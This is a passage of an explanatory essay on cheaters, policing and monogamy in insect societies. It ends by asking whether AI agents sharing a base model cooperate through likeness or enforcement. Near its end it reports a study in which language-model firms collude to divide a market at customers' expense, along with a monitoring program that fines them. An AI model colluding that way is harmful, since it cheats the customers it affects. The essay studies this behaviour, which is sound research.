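The benefit to the colony is an inference, because nobody measured the output of colonies that did not police. Without larvae present, ants can develop their ovaries and lay within five to nine days. An ant that ignored larvae might therefore lay several times in a cycle, and a colony of such ants might produce more eggs than a normal one. Because such colonies have not taken over, Teseo and colleagues conclude that keeping the cycle must benefit the colony more than the extra eggs would. They accept that policing may have first evolved in a sexually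 reproducing ancestor, in which relatives did compete. In *Social Evolution*, a commentary on the study, Oldroyd (2013) also took it as evidence that colony economics are important.

### A lineage that hardly works

The Japanese ant *Pristomyrmex punctatus* also has no queens. Normal females lay eggs when young and do other work as they age. Some colonies contain larger females that have more ovarioles and do little except lay eggs.

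If these large females had the same genes as their nestmates, they could be specialised egg-layers, much like queens. Dobata, Sasaki and colleagues tested this in *Cheater genotypes in the parthenogenetic ant Pristomyrmex punctatus* (2009), using one mitochondrial marker and three microsatellites. They found 30 genotypes, whose frequencies differed strongly between large and normal females. One genotype occurred only in large females and persisted across the generations sampled. The researchers concluded that it was a separate lineage of cheaters that had arisen within the species. Some other genotypes produced both forms, probably depending on food, so not every large female belongs to the cheater lineage.

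The cheaters create a public goods dilemma in their colonies, much like the tragedy of the commons in *Melipona*. *Public goods dilemma in asexual ant societies* (Dobata and Tsuji, 2013) compared cheaters and workers experimentally. In mixed groups, cheaters survived and reproduced better than workers, but groups made up only of cheaters produced no offspring.

A simple model shows how both results can be true. Suppose a colony's output falls in proportion to the share of cheaters, x, and each cheater lays twice as many eggs as a worker. If every egg is equally likely to survive, the number of offspring per cheater is

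2(1 − x)/(1 + x)

and the number per worker is half that, on a scale where a worker in a colony without cheaters has one. These figures are invented, not measurements of the ants.

| Cheaters in the colony | Offspring per cheater | Offspring per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| 33% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 0 | – |

Within a mixed colony, a cheater always does twice as well as a worker, so cheaters increase. But once they make up more than a third of the colony, they do worse than workers in a colony without cheaters. Starting from 1 per cent, they would pass a third in about six generations and half in about seven.

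A cheater lineage that stayed in one colony would therefore soon destroy it and die out. Yet Dobata, Sasaki and colleagues (2011), in *Persistence of the single lineage of transmissible 'social cancer'*, inferred that the lineage they studied had lasted 200 to 9,200 generations. The best explanation is that cheaters move between colonies, which would let the lineage outlive the colonies it harms, as an infection can outlive its hosts. The same cheater genotype turned up in several colonies whose other members had different genotypes.

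### Clonal reproduction does not make nestmates clones

In *P. punctatus*, a cheater's daughters are her clones, but the workers that feed them belong to other lineages. If she worked, she would mostly help those other lineages, so relatedness gives her little reason to work. The cheaters look like a counterexample to Hamilton's rule only if "clonal species" is taken to mean that everyone in a colony has the same genes.

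Average relatedness falls quickly when clones mix. If a colony contains two unrelated clones in shares x and 1 − x, the average relatedness between two of its members is

x² + (1 − x)²

in a large colony. With equal shares this is 0.5. If only 15 per cent of the ants belong to the smaller clone, it is already slightly below 0.75, the value for ordinary full sisters. A mixed colony of a clonal species can therefore have more potential for conflict than a family produced by sex.

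Mixing is common in *P. punctatus*. *Colony Fusion in a Parthenogenetic Ant, Pristomyrmex punctatus* describes cooperation between unrelated workers, and colonies can contain several genotypes even when they have no cheaters. But the ants discriminate against strangers, and Nakamura and Dobata (2025) propose in a conference poster, *Discrimination against non-nestmates functions to exclude socially parasitic conspecifics*, that this keeps cheaters out. Such discrimination would be a form of enforcement, and it would also keep relatedness high within the colony. A similar invasion occurs in honeybees, where one clone of Cape honeybee workers has been entering colonies of another African subspecies since 1990 and laying eggs that the hosts rear, according to *Cancer*, a paper on the ecology of tumours.

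### A cheater born inside a clone

Cheating can begin among true clones as well as arrive with a lineage from outside. *A caste differentiation mutant elucidates the evolution of socially parasitic ants* (Trible, Chandra and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in a laboratory colony of *O. biroi*. Some ants in the colony were about the size of workers but had wings as pupae. These queen-like mutants had the same microsatellite genotypes as the clone around them and had arisen in it only a few generations earlier.

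The trait was entirely hereditary. Eggs from the mutants always grew into mutants, even when normal ants reared them, and normal eggs reared by mutants grew into normal ants. The likely cause is a change in a supergene, a block of neighbouring genes that ants inherit as a unit. Normal ants of this clone have two different versions of it, while the mutants have two copies of the same one.

The mutants laid 0.43 eggs a day, compared with 0.19 for normal ants, and did less of the foraging. In eight groups that were half mutants and half normal ants, mutant scouts started 12 raids and normal scouts started 54. Raiding parties averaged 3.9 ants in all-mutant groups, compared with 8.8 in normal groups.

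Mutants did best when they were rare. All mutant pupae survived when they made up 10 per cent or less of the pupae in a colony, but only about half survived when they made up more than 50 per cent. Many died while shedding their pupal skins, perhaps because of their wings. About 98.5 per cent of normal pupae survived whatever the mix. Counting only eggs and pupal survival, a rare mutant would leave about 2.3 times as many offspring as a normal ant, but a common one only about 1.15 times as many. Mutant larvae also survived less well than normal larvae in evenly mixed groups, which could remove the rest of the advantage.

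This matters for whether cheaters can persist. The theoretical paper *The evolution of manipulative cheating* points out that cheaters and cooperators should coexist only if cheaters do better when they are less common. But pupal survival in laboratory colonies is only part of the answer, because mutants that forage less would also leave a colony short of food as they spread.

The mutants differ from their nestmates in very little of their DNA, but that small part makes them lay more and forage less. Hamilton's rule depends on whether relatives share the genes that affect the behaviour. Relatedness calculated from parentage is a good guide to this in an ordinary family, but not when a new mutation arises in a clone. Selection can therefore favour a mutant within the colony even when relatedness across the genome is 0.99.

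Policing did not stop the mutants either. Trible and colleagues saw no aggression towards the mutants while rearing them, although workers of the same species kill genetically identical nestmates whose ovaries are active at the wrong time. Workers may detect mistimed reproduction but not greater fertility. Quanta Magazine's *A Mutation Turned Ants Into Parasites in One Generation* (2023) adds that the mutants smell like workers, which would make them harder to detect.

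It is uncertain how easily such cheaters arise in other clones. The geneticist Michel Chapuisat told Quanta Magazine that the supergene probably evolved over a long time in an ancestor that reproduced sexually. If so, the mutation reactivated traits that selection had already assembled, rather than creating a parasite from nothing. Such mutants probably also occur outside the laboratory, since Daniel Kronauer, one of the researchers, had found two similar ants in the first wild colony he collected on Okinawa in 2008.

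Whether cheaters persist in the long term depends on whether they can reach new colonies. Teseo and colleagues expected mutant cheaters in clonal groups to be unstable and therefore rare. *O. biroi* colonies reject foreign ants, which should confine most cheaters to the colony where they arose. In *P. punctatus*, unrelated ants do join the same colonies, and a cheating lineage that may also have begun as a mutation has lasted for at least 200 generations.

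## Did family structure or enforcement come first?

Clonal colonies are rare. Most insect societies are families, and the first workers were probably daughters that stayed in their mother's nest and helped instead of leaving to breed. Those daughters gave up more than a honeybee worker does, because they could still mate and so have daughters as well as sons. Egg-eating may explain why modern workers lay so few eggs, but it doesn't explain why the first workers stayed when they could have bred elsewhere.

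### The monogamy argument

Jacobus Boomsma set out the main explanation in 2007 and developed it in *Lifetime monogamy and the evolution of eusociality* (2009). Suppose a daughter that stays gives up c offspring of her own and helps her mother rear b extra siblings. Selection favours staying when

b × (average relatedness to siblings) > c × (relatedness to offspring)

If her mother mated with only one male, both relatedness values are 0.5 and cancel. That leaves b > c, so she gains by staying if she can rear even slightly more siblings than offspring. With k fathers, her average relatedness to siblings falls to 0.25 + 0.25/k, and she must rear more than 2k/(k + 1) siblings for each offspring she gives up.

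The mother must have only one mate in her lifetime, because offspring by a second mate would be half-siblings of the earlier ones. Queens in most ants, bees and wasps meet this condition by mating before they found a nest and then using stored sperm. The argument does not depend on haplodiploidy, and *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (2023) applies it to termites too.

Boomsma regards lifetime monogamy as necessary but not sufficient for permanent worker castes. Helping must also be productive, and in most insects a daughter can presumably do at least as well by breeding alone.

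### Single mating at eight origins

Some biologists had suggested that close relatedness was a consequence of social life rather than a cause. Hughes, Oldroyd and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Ancestral monogamy shows kin selection is key to the evolution of eusociality*, using data on the number of mates per female in 267 species of social bees, wasps and ants. They combined these data with the species' family tree to infer the mating habits of their ancestors.

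Hughes and colleagues inferred that queens mated with only one male at the base of all eight independent social lineages they examined, and found that multiple mating always evolved later. In the fungus-growing ants, for example, queens mate with several males only in some later branches, so the simplest explanation is that queens in the group's ancestor mated once.

This is good evidence about the order of events but weaker about the cause. The biologist E. O. Wilson objected, in Scientific American's *Monogamy and the Queen Bee*, that the study left out many lineages that never became social. Olejarz and colleagues similarly noted that all eight lineages also had haplodiploid ancestors, which proves little because solitary bees and wasps are haplodiploid too.

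The strength of the evidence from the eight origins therefore depends on how common single mating was among all the ancestors, social or not. If half of them mated once and the number of matings had no effect on whether sociality evolved, all eight origins would fall among the single maters only 0.4 per cent of the time. The probability rises to 43 per cent if nine-tenths mated once. Both figures assume that the eight lineages are independent, although several may have inherited single mating from the same ancestor.

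Boomsma (2025), in *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera*, says that multiple mating is rare in several groups of bees and wasps that are solitary or have simple societies. That makes single mating at the eight origins more believable but less informative.

Birds and mammals provide a better test of whether monogamy causes helping, because researchers have compared species with and without helpers. Davies and Gardner cite studies of both groups in which helping is associated with monogamy. However, those helpers can usually breed later, so the studies concern the origin of helping, not of a permanent caste. There is less dispute about whether family structure or enforcement came first. In *Natural selection drives the evolution of ant life cycles* (2014), Wilson and Nowak, who criticise explanations based on relatedness, also treat monogamy as prevalent at the origin of insect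 societies and offer their own explanation for it.

### Why queens could later take more mates

Hughes and colleagues found queens with more than two effective mates only in lineages whose workers had lost the ability to mate. The monogamy argument explains why. If daughters can still leave and breed, a mother that takes a second mate makes helping less worthwhile for them and may lose her workforce. Workers that cannot mate have little to gain by leaving, since a lone worker could at best rear a few sons. Queens could then take extra mates without driving their helpers away, and could benefit from doing so, perhaps because a more varied workforce resists disease better. Extra mates also gave workers a reason, based on relatedness, to police each other.

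### Does single mating help workers give up laying?

The model by Olejarz and colleagues begins after this stage, with workers that cannot mate but can lay male eggs. In the model, a gene stops workers from laying if they carry two copies. When the gene is rare, the first colonies it affects are those in which the mother has one copy and one male she mated with carries the gene. Half of her workers then have two copies and do not lay if she mated once, but only a quarter do if she mated twice.

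In this model, a small gain in colony output is not always enough for a gene for worker sterility to spread, because a worker who stops laying replaces sons (relatedness 0.5) with brothers (0.25) and nephews. If the queen mates once and workers initially produce all the males, colonies in which half the workers are sterile must be at least 20 per cent more productive for the gene to spread. The required gain is smaller if the queen initially produces more of the males.

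Single mating also has no consistent advantage in the model. In one example, the queen produces 80 per cent of males when all workers lay and 90 per cent when a quarter of them stop. If output rises in proportion to the share of sterile workers, complete sterility would have to raise it by 4.8 per cent for the gene to spread under double mating and by 5.4 per cent under single mating.

Davies and Gardner reached a different conclusion by changing two assumptions. They allowed for genes that make only some carriers sterile, and they distinguished altruistic sterility from what they call spiteful sterility, in which a worker that stops laying eggs harms the colony or reduces the number of sons other workers have.

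The example above involves this kind of spite. When a quarter of the workers stop laying, the workers' share of males falls by half, from 20 to 10 per cent, so the workers that still lay must also lose sons. If the workers' share fell by only a quarter, to 15 per cent, the same equations would require a 7.3 per cent rise under double mating, and single mating would have the advantage.

Genes that make only some of their carriers sterile matter when colonies do best with only a few sterile workers. If colony output peaks when a quarter of workers are sterile, a gene that sterilizes every carrier may spread when queens mate twice but make too many workers sterile when queens mate once. A gene that sterilizes half of its carriers would produce the optimal quarter when queens mate once.

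Davies and Gardner tested 500,000 randomly generated relationships between sterility and output, excluding spite. In 7 per cent of them, sterility could spread if queens mated once but not if they mated twice, and there were none in which the reverse was true. In the other 93 per cent, the number of mates did not affect whether sterility could spread, though it may have affected how far it spread. In another example, selection leads to 69 per cent of workers being sterile when queens mate once and 48 per cent when they mate four times.

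Partial effects are the more realistic assumption, because ovaries develop by degrees and the share of workers that lay varies widely between species. Spite is harder to rule out. Olejarz and colleagues suggest that a queen might destroy a larger share of workers' eggs when fewer workers lay. Davies and Gardner accept that this could happen but doubt that it is common. The exceptions to Davies and Gardner's rule may therefore be colonies that already have policing. In colonies without policing, there is a strong case that single mating favours worker sterility, although Olejarz and colleagues are right that we cannot predict the outcome from mating numbers without data on output.

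Neither result settles how workers first arose, because the main models start with workers that have already lost the ability to mate. Davies and Gardner also modelled the earlier step, in which females stop leaving the nest, and again found that single mating favours this step.

### Could mothers have forced daughters to help?

All these results assume that a worker's own genes control her sterility. *Hamilton's rule is essential but insufficient for understanding monogamy's role* (2019) reports Nonacs's point that the number of mates a mother has should make no difference if she imposes the sterility. In 1974 the biologist Richard Alexander proposed that insect societies began with parents forcing some offspring to help.

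A mother is twice as closely related to her offspring as to her grandchildren, so she gains if a daughter rears more than one sibling for every two offspring the daughter gives up. The daughter must rear more siblings than that to gain herself.

| Fathers | Siblings per offspring given up, for the mother to gain | Siblings per offspring given up, for the daughter to gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 0.5 | more than 1 |
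| 2 | more than 0.5 | more than 1.33 |
| 10 | more than 0.5 | more than 1.82 |

Between the two limits, mother and daughter are in conflict. In 1978 Eric Charnov pointed out that a daughter rearing full siblings has no reason to resist, because she is as closely related to them as to her own offspring. Single mating therefore makes both coercion and voluntary helping easier. Ratnieks and Wenseleers note that Charnov's argument holds only if the daughter's labour is as productive in her mother's nest as in her own. If it is less productive, selection favours resistance even under single mating.

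Ratnieks and Wenseleers judged in 2008 that there was little evidence for coercion at the origin of insect societies. Coercion does occur in simple societies. In the bee *Exoneura robusta*, for instance, the queen can keep mated workers from re-entering the nest. But societies in that bee's group are about 40 million years old, and this behaviour makes sense only where workers already exist, so it probably evolved later. Underfeeding larvae could have come first, but Ratnieks and Wenseleers found little evidence that poor feeding forces females in simple societies to help.

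They also argued that insect societies should be more common if coercion had started them, since mothers gain from coercion and daughters have little reason to resist. This argument is weak because single mating should also make voluntary helping easy, and voluntary helping is rare too. Helping may seldom have been productive enough in either case.

### Manipulation that becomes voluntary

Newer models suggest that coercion could have caused offspring to start helping without leaving clear traces. In *Eusociality through conflict dissolution* (2021), González-Forero and Peña modelled a mother that mates once and rears two broods, the second with help from the first. She manipulates some offspring into helping when it does not benefit them, and selection favours offspring that resist. Resistance can spread until helping disappears if her fertility cannot evolve. But if it can, she evolves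 to lay more eggs because she has helpers, so each helper saves more siblings. Eventually helping benefits the helpers, and selection no longer favours resistance.

This works only if helpers reduce what the mother loses by laying more eggs, for example by improving her survival. González-Forero and Peña note that females with more helpers are often more fertile, as the model requires. But a small change can alter the outcome. In one pair of simulations, raising the genetic variation in the mother's reproductive effort by about a ninth changed the result from resistance to lasting help.

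The hypothesis is hard to test because coerced and voluntary origins can produce the same kind of society. In *Stable eusociality via maternal manipulation when resistance is costless* (2015), González-Forero showed that a queen's honest signal can evolve from manipulation, so honest queen pheromones today do not rule out a coercive origin. González-Forero and Peña suggest that the honeybee queen's complex pheromone may be a relic of an old arms race, but that arms race could have happened long after workers evolved.

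### Small daughters and several mates

A later model challenges the need for single mating. In *Maternal manipulation of offspring size can trigger the evolution of eusociality*, Rees-Baylis, Pen and Kreider (2024) simulated 1,000 nests over a million years. Mothers could evolve to produce smaller daughters in spring, and daughters could evolve to stay or leave depending on their size.

When being small harmed a female's breeding and helping equally, helpers evolved only if mothers had fewer than about 1.3 mates on average, whether or not mothers controlled their daughters' size. When small females did worse as breeders than as helpers, maternal control allowed societies to evolve at an average of 1.4 mates. With more mates, some daughters helped and others left. At two mates, helpers evolved in only 6 of 20 simulation runs, and they averaged 2.83 units in size, compared with 4.15 under single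 mating. Mothers with two mates had evolved to produce daughters too small to do well alone.

da Silva (2024), in *Eusocial workers must evolve before maternal control*, objected that a mother gains nothing from undersized daughters unless they already tend to stay and help. If they leave, she has simply produced poor breeders. The simulation supplies some of this behaviour from the start, because 3 per cent of daughters stay and every daughter that stays helps. It therefore shows how manipulation could spread helping, but not how helping began.

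Boomsma replied that the model does not address his hypothesis, which concerns only castes fixed before adulthood. He accepts that mothers may manipulate helpers that can still breed, but argues that coercion cannot establish a permanent caste. He also rejects the assumption that permanent castes evolved from societies of such helpers. If they did, societies that began with coercion could still have led to permanent castes. Rees-Baylis and colleagues concede that if the number of mates could evolve in their model, single mating might well evolve first.

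There are fewer measurements than models. In some bees with simple societies, mothers underfeed certain daughters, which then tend to stay in the nest. Small workers are not proof of coercion, however. Couchoux and Field (2019) point out in *Parental manipulation of offspring size in social groups* that a paper wasp queen might make her workers small just to have more of them.

The most direct evidence on productivity comes from the paper wasp *Polistes gallicus*. According to *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* (2025), workers could in principle evolve when queens mate two or three times, if colonies grow fast enough. At the growth rate measured in this wasp, workers could evolve only if queens mated once and daughters helped for enough of the early season. A living social wasp is an imperfect guide to its solitary ancestors, but this result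 suggests that single mating mattered in practice, even if theory does not require it.

### The most likely order

| Step | Evidence | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Females mate once | inferred at all eight origins studied | whether it caused helping or was simply common |
| Daughters stay and help | Hamilton's rule, if helping is productive | whether mothers coerced them at first |
| Workers lose the ability to mate | high numbers of mates occur only in such lineages | how the loss happened |
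| Some queens take several mates | always a later change | why it benefits queens |
| Policing makes workers lay less | comparisons between species and with queenless colonies | when policing began |

Policing could have evolved before multiple mating. *Polistes chinensis* queens mate once and kill up to 70 per cent of workers' eggs, and workers police each other in the European hornet, whose queens also mate once. Egg-eating may be older than insect societies, since Ratnieks and Wenseleers cite a solitary digger wasp that ate an egg laid by an intruder. A mother with this habit could have policed her daughters as soon as they stayed and laid eggs in her nest, but eating their eggs would not have stopped them from leaving to breed.

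## Do AI agents built from one base model cooperate because they are alike, or because rules are enforced?

Copies of one AI model are more alike than the members of most insect families. An AI agent is a program in which a language model not only produces text but also takes actions, such as making offers or running code. Many agents can run on one base model, and they may have to share resources, trade with each other or work on a joint task. Biologists' question about worker insects therefore also applies to these agents, namely whether they cooperate because of their common origin or because cooperation is enforced.

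### Likeness and a shared stake

A common base model doesn't make two agents identical. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, point out that exact copies need the same base model, stored at the same numerical precision, with the same surrounding software and the same instructions. They think such pairs rarely meet in practice. Developers may have fine-tuned one agent by training it further. It can then keep nearly all of its base model and still differ in whether it cooperates, like the cheaters that arise among clonal ants. Two agents can also run on the same unaltered model but serve different users.

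Relatedness gives an insect a stake in her nestmates' success because they carry copies of her genes. AI agents built from one base model tend to make the same decisions, but their common origin doesn't give them a stake in each other's success. Whether they have one depends on their instructions and training. If one copy has to sell a car for as much as possible and another has to buy it for as little as possible, they may reason in the same way, but the other loses every pound that one gains.

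| Agents | Do they decide alike? | Does one gain when the other succeeds? |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies on a joint task | yes | yes |
| Copies serving different users | mostly | only where the users' interests overlap |
| Fine-tuned variants of one model | depends on the further training | depends on their instructions |
| Different base models on a joint task | less, but often to a large extent | yes |

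### Robots that evolved a stake in each other

In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) set relatedness directly, which is hard to do with insects. They simulated 200 groups of eight small robots that pushed food items to a white wall. For each item it delivered, a robot could either keep a reward c or give it up so that the other seven shared a reward b. In each robot, 33 genes set the strengths of the 33 connections in the network that controlled it. Robots with higher scores passed on more genes, over 500 generations.

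The researchers controlled relatedness by filling each group with clones in different proportions. Relatedness was then the chance that a robot's groupmate was its clone. In a group with six robots of one type and two unrelated robots, for instance, it was

(6 × 5)/(8 × 7) = 0.54

The experiment used five levels of relatedness from 0 to 1 and five ratios of c to b, with 20 populations for each combination. Altruism evolved whenever relatedness was greater than c/b, as Hamilton's rule predicts, and stayed close to zero when relatedness was smaller. When the two were equal, robots shared about half of the items, with large differences between populations, as expected if selection favoured neither choice.

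These robots could not remember past encounters or prefer some groupmates to others, so they could not punish selfish ones, and relatedness produced altruism without enforcement. Another simulation, *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, had a similar result with pairs. Robots paired with their own clones evolved to help often, while robots with random partners evolved to help less than they would have by chance.

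The result depends on selection, because when a robot shared a reward with its clones, copies of its genes became more common in the next generation. Copies of a language model have no such incentive to cooperate merely because they are copies. Developers could create one by rewarding each agent in training for its whole group's results, but they could do the same for agents with different base models.

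### Likeness as a reason to cooperate

Likeness might still make cooperation worthwhile for agents with separate goals. The standard test is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the version used in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), both players get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting therefore raises a player's payoff by 1 and lowers its partner's by 2, whatever the partner does.

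Now suppose that if one agent changes its choice, its partner makes the same change with probability s. If both are defecting, an agent that switches to cooperation expects 2s instead of 1. If both are cooperating, an agent that switches to defection expects

s × 1 + (1 − s) × 3 = 3 − 2s

instead of 2. In both cases, cooperation is better when s is above 0.5.

Hamilton's rule gives the same threshold: if an actor gives up 1 to give its partner 2, the rule favors cooperation when 2r > 1. But r measures how much the partner's gain counts for the actor, while s measures how likely the partner is to act the same way. The difference matters when only one side can help. A clonal ant should still give up 1 to give her sister 2 even if the sister can never give anything back, but an AI agent with its own goal gains nothing from helping a copy that has no matching decision to make. Much of the help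 in an insect colony is one-sided, since larvae do not feed the workers that feed them.

The argument from likeness is also controversial. It holds under evidential decision theory, because an agent's choice is evidence of what a similar agent will choose, but not under causal decision theory, because the choice does not cause the partner to do anything. An earlier theoretical paper, *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), avoids part of this dispute. As Kundu and colleagues describe it, each player submits a program, and before acting, both programs receive a number that measures how much they differ. A program can then cooperate or not depending on that number. The paper assumes that the measure is credible and leaves open how to obtain it.

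### How language models treat their copies

Agents built from one model tend to behave alike. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) sorted agents by how they responded to others in a shared-resource experiment and found that 92 per cent of Claude agents, 95 per cent of Nova agents and all Llama agents were of one cooperative type. Human groups are more varied and include free-riders. A shared stake did not seem to explain the agents' uniformity. For 141 of the 540 agents, taking a lot was the only way to stay solvent and harmed nobody else. Yet none of them took the maximum, and between 22 and 32 per cent became insolvent. Their training or instructions may have led them to cooperate regardless of the payoffs, though the experiment was a pilot and other explanations are possible.

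Agents that behave alike may still not cooperate. When Tewolde and colleagues tested six recent models in four one-off games of this type, all six defected throughout, so two copies of any one of them would both defect.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) points out that when every member of a group is the same model, agents that respond to the stakes can produce the same pattern of play as agents that follow a fixed rule. Cooperation in such a group therefore does not show that the agents cooperate because they are alike. To tell whether agents are responding to the stakes or following a fixed rule, researchers have to change the stakes or put the model among partners with known, fixed behaviour.

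Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested how models behave in a 20-round public goods game when they are told that they are playing against themselves. In each round, every player received 10 points and could put some into a common pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. In a group of four, a player gets back only 0.4 of each point it contributes, but the group gains 0.6.

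In the first two of their three studies, Long and Teplica paired different models and falsely told each that it was playing itself. The third is more relevant because it used groups of four real copies. They told some groups that they were copies, and others only that they were playing other AI agents.

| Model | Effect of knowing, when told to serve the group | Effect of knowing, when told to serve itself |
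|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | up to 2.5 points more | no clear effect |
| Llama 4 Maverick | up to 1.5 points more | less |
| Qwen3 | more in the first five rounds | up to 2.5 points more |
| GPT-4o | no clear effect | no clear effect |

Across all three kinds of instruction, including a neutral one, 7 of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant. Knowing about a shared origin can evidently change behaviour, but the direction of the change depends on the model and the instructions. In the first study, models instructed to serve the group contributed less when they believed they faced themselves. Every group in the third study consisted of copies, so that experiment measures the effect of knowing about a common origin, not of having one.

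Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a score from 0 to 100 per cent for how similar their partner was to them before a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Without a score, eight of the nine defected essentially every time. Six cooperated more as the score rose, and reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 per cent of trials at a score of 80 per cent, but never when the score was close to 100. Each of these figures comes from only ten trials.

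The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated because they were alike, not because they had a stake in each other's success. They mostly justified their choices by their own payoff, arguing that a similar partner would choose the same action, and seldom mentioned the partner's welfare. A model's stated reasons may differ from what determines its choice, but here they match the behaviour.

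Two results suggest that likeness is an unreliable basis for cooperation. First, models cooperated much less in a public goods game with more than two players, although in theory a similarity of 50 per cent should be enough there too. Second, some models responded to meaningless similarity scores. When Kundu and colleagues told five models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only two largely ignored it, and even those two sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 per cent. An agent that cooperates with anything bearing the right label is easy to exploit, much as workers that police egg-laying can be fooled by a worker's egg that carries the queen's mark.

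Models can also have real similarities without sharing a base model. Models from different companies answered questions about morality and personality similarly enough that they cooperated in most games once they were given their similarity scores. Kundu and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Za, Panos and Cuheln in which cooperation depended on whether models expected their partner to reason the same way, not on whether the partner was the same model.

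Agents that start out alike may not stay alike if they copy whatever strategy scores best. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated this process with three models and three games. In large groups, selfish strategies took over in every game. In groups of four, selection between groups partly restored cooperation in two of the three games.

### Agents that can punish free-riders

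In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let agents enforce cooperation themselves. Seven agents, apparently all from the same model in each run, played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend one token to give another agent a token or take three away from it.

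Enforcement would have taken few tokens. If all seven agents are in one group, an agent that contributes nothing saves 20 tokens but loses its share of the return on them, 20 × 1.6/7, or about 4.6, for a net gain of 15.4. If each of the other six spends one token on punishment, the free-rider loses 18 tokens, which is more than it gained.

| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer |
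|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% |

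The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from a single run each, and the others are averages of five.

If each run did use a single model, the agents in every run shared an origin, yet average contributions ranged from 5.4 to 18.7 tokens. A common base model is therefore not enough for cooperation. The o1 and o3 models, trained to reason at length before answering, mostly did worse than the others. This difference may no longer hold, because newer models of both kinds defected in the one-off games that Tewolde and colleagues used.

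Models that chose sanctions more often also contributed more, with a correlation of about 0.75 across the nine rows. This is weak evidence that sanctions caused the contributions, because the agents chose their own group, and those inclined to cooperate may prefer a group where they can reward others. GPT-4o agents contributed well without punishing anyone, while medium-effort o3-mini agents always chose sanctions but contributed only about half of their tokens. GPT-4o agents might have contributed because of the threat of punishment, as in acquiescence, or out of a cooperative habit. To find out, researchers would have to assign agents to the two groups at random.

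In the human experiment that inspired this one, people contributed an average of 18.3 tokens and gave 1.66 punishments for every reward, whereas all the models rewarded more than they punished. If agents are reluctant to punish, a group of them could be very vulnerable to a single determined free-rider. Testing a group made up of one cooperative model would never reveal this.

### Institutions that researchers impose

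Tewolde and colleagues changed the rules of the game for all players instead of letting players choose whether to enforce cooperation. One change let agents sign contracts that moved payoffs between them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a contract might require a lone defector to pay its partner 2. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1 instead of 3, while cooperating earns 2, so cooperation is better whatever the partner does. Another let agents hand their decision to a mediator, which cooperates for them only if the others have done the same.

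Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation between capable models. Playing the game repeatedly also helped, but much less when partners changed. When the researchers let higher-scoring models increase in number, cooperation became more common under these rules but less common in large groups without them. This suggests that good enforcement can withstand selection for self-interest.

Kundu and colleagues roughly compared these mechanisms with similarity scores. When the scores were based on agreement about moral questions or personality, agents achieved about 72 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation, slightly more than with a mediator. When the models judged similarity themselves, they reached 80 per cent, which was the best result and roughly matched contracts. When the scores came from a test of expert knowledge, on which the models' answers differed greatly, the figure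 was below 2 per cent. The two studies used different models, so the ranking is uncertain. Likeness can work about as well as enforcement when agents know about it and believe it matters, but small changes in how researchers measure it can remove nearly all of its effect.

Only one of these experiments varies both common origin and enforcement. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which two firms, each run by a language model, decided how much of two products to make. The firms could raise their profits by dividing the market, each specialising in one product. Cooperation here is collusion, which harms customers, and enforcement is meant to prevent it.

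Both firms ran on the same model in three of the six pairings and on different models in the other three. Each pair played under three sets of rules. The first had no ban on collusion, and the second put a written ban in the firms' instructions. Under the third, a separate program looked for signs of collusion in the market data and issued warnings, then fines of 35 to 100 per cent of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. The reasoning resembles the model of acquiescence, in that collusion stops paying when the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size at least equals the extra profit.

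The researchers scored collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). The table gives averages over 15 runs for each pair and set of rules.

| Firms | No ban | Written ban | Enforced ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Both GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Both Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
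| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
| **Average, same model** | 2.98 | 2.91 | 1.84 |
| **Average, different models** | 3.22 | 3.13 | 1.80 |

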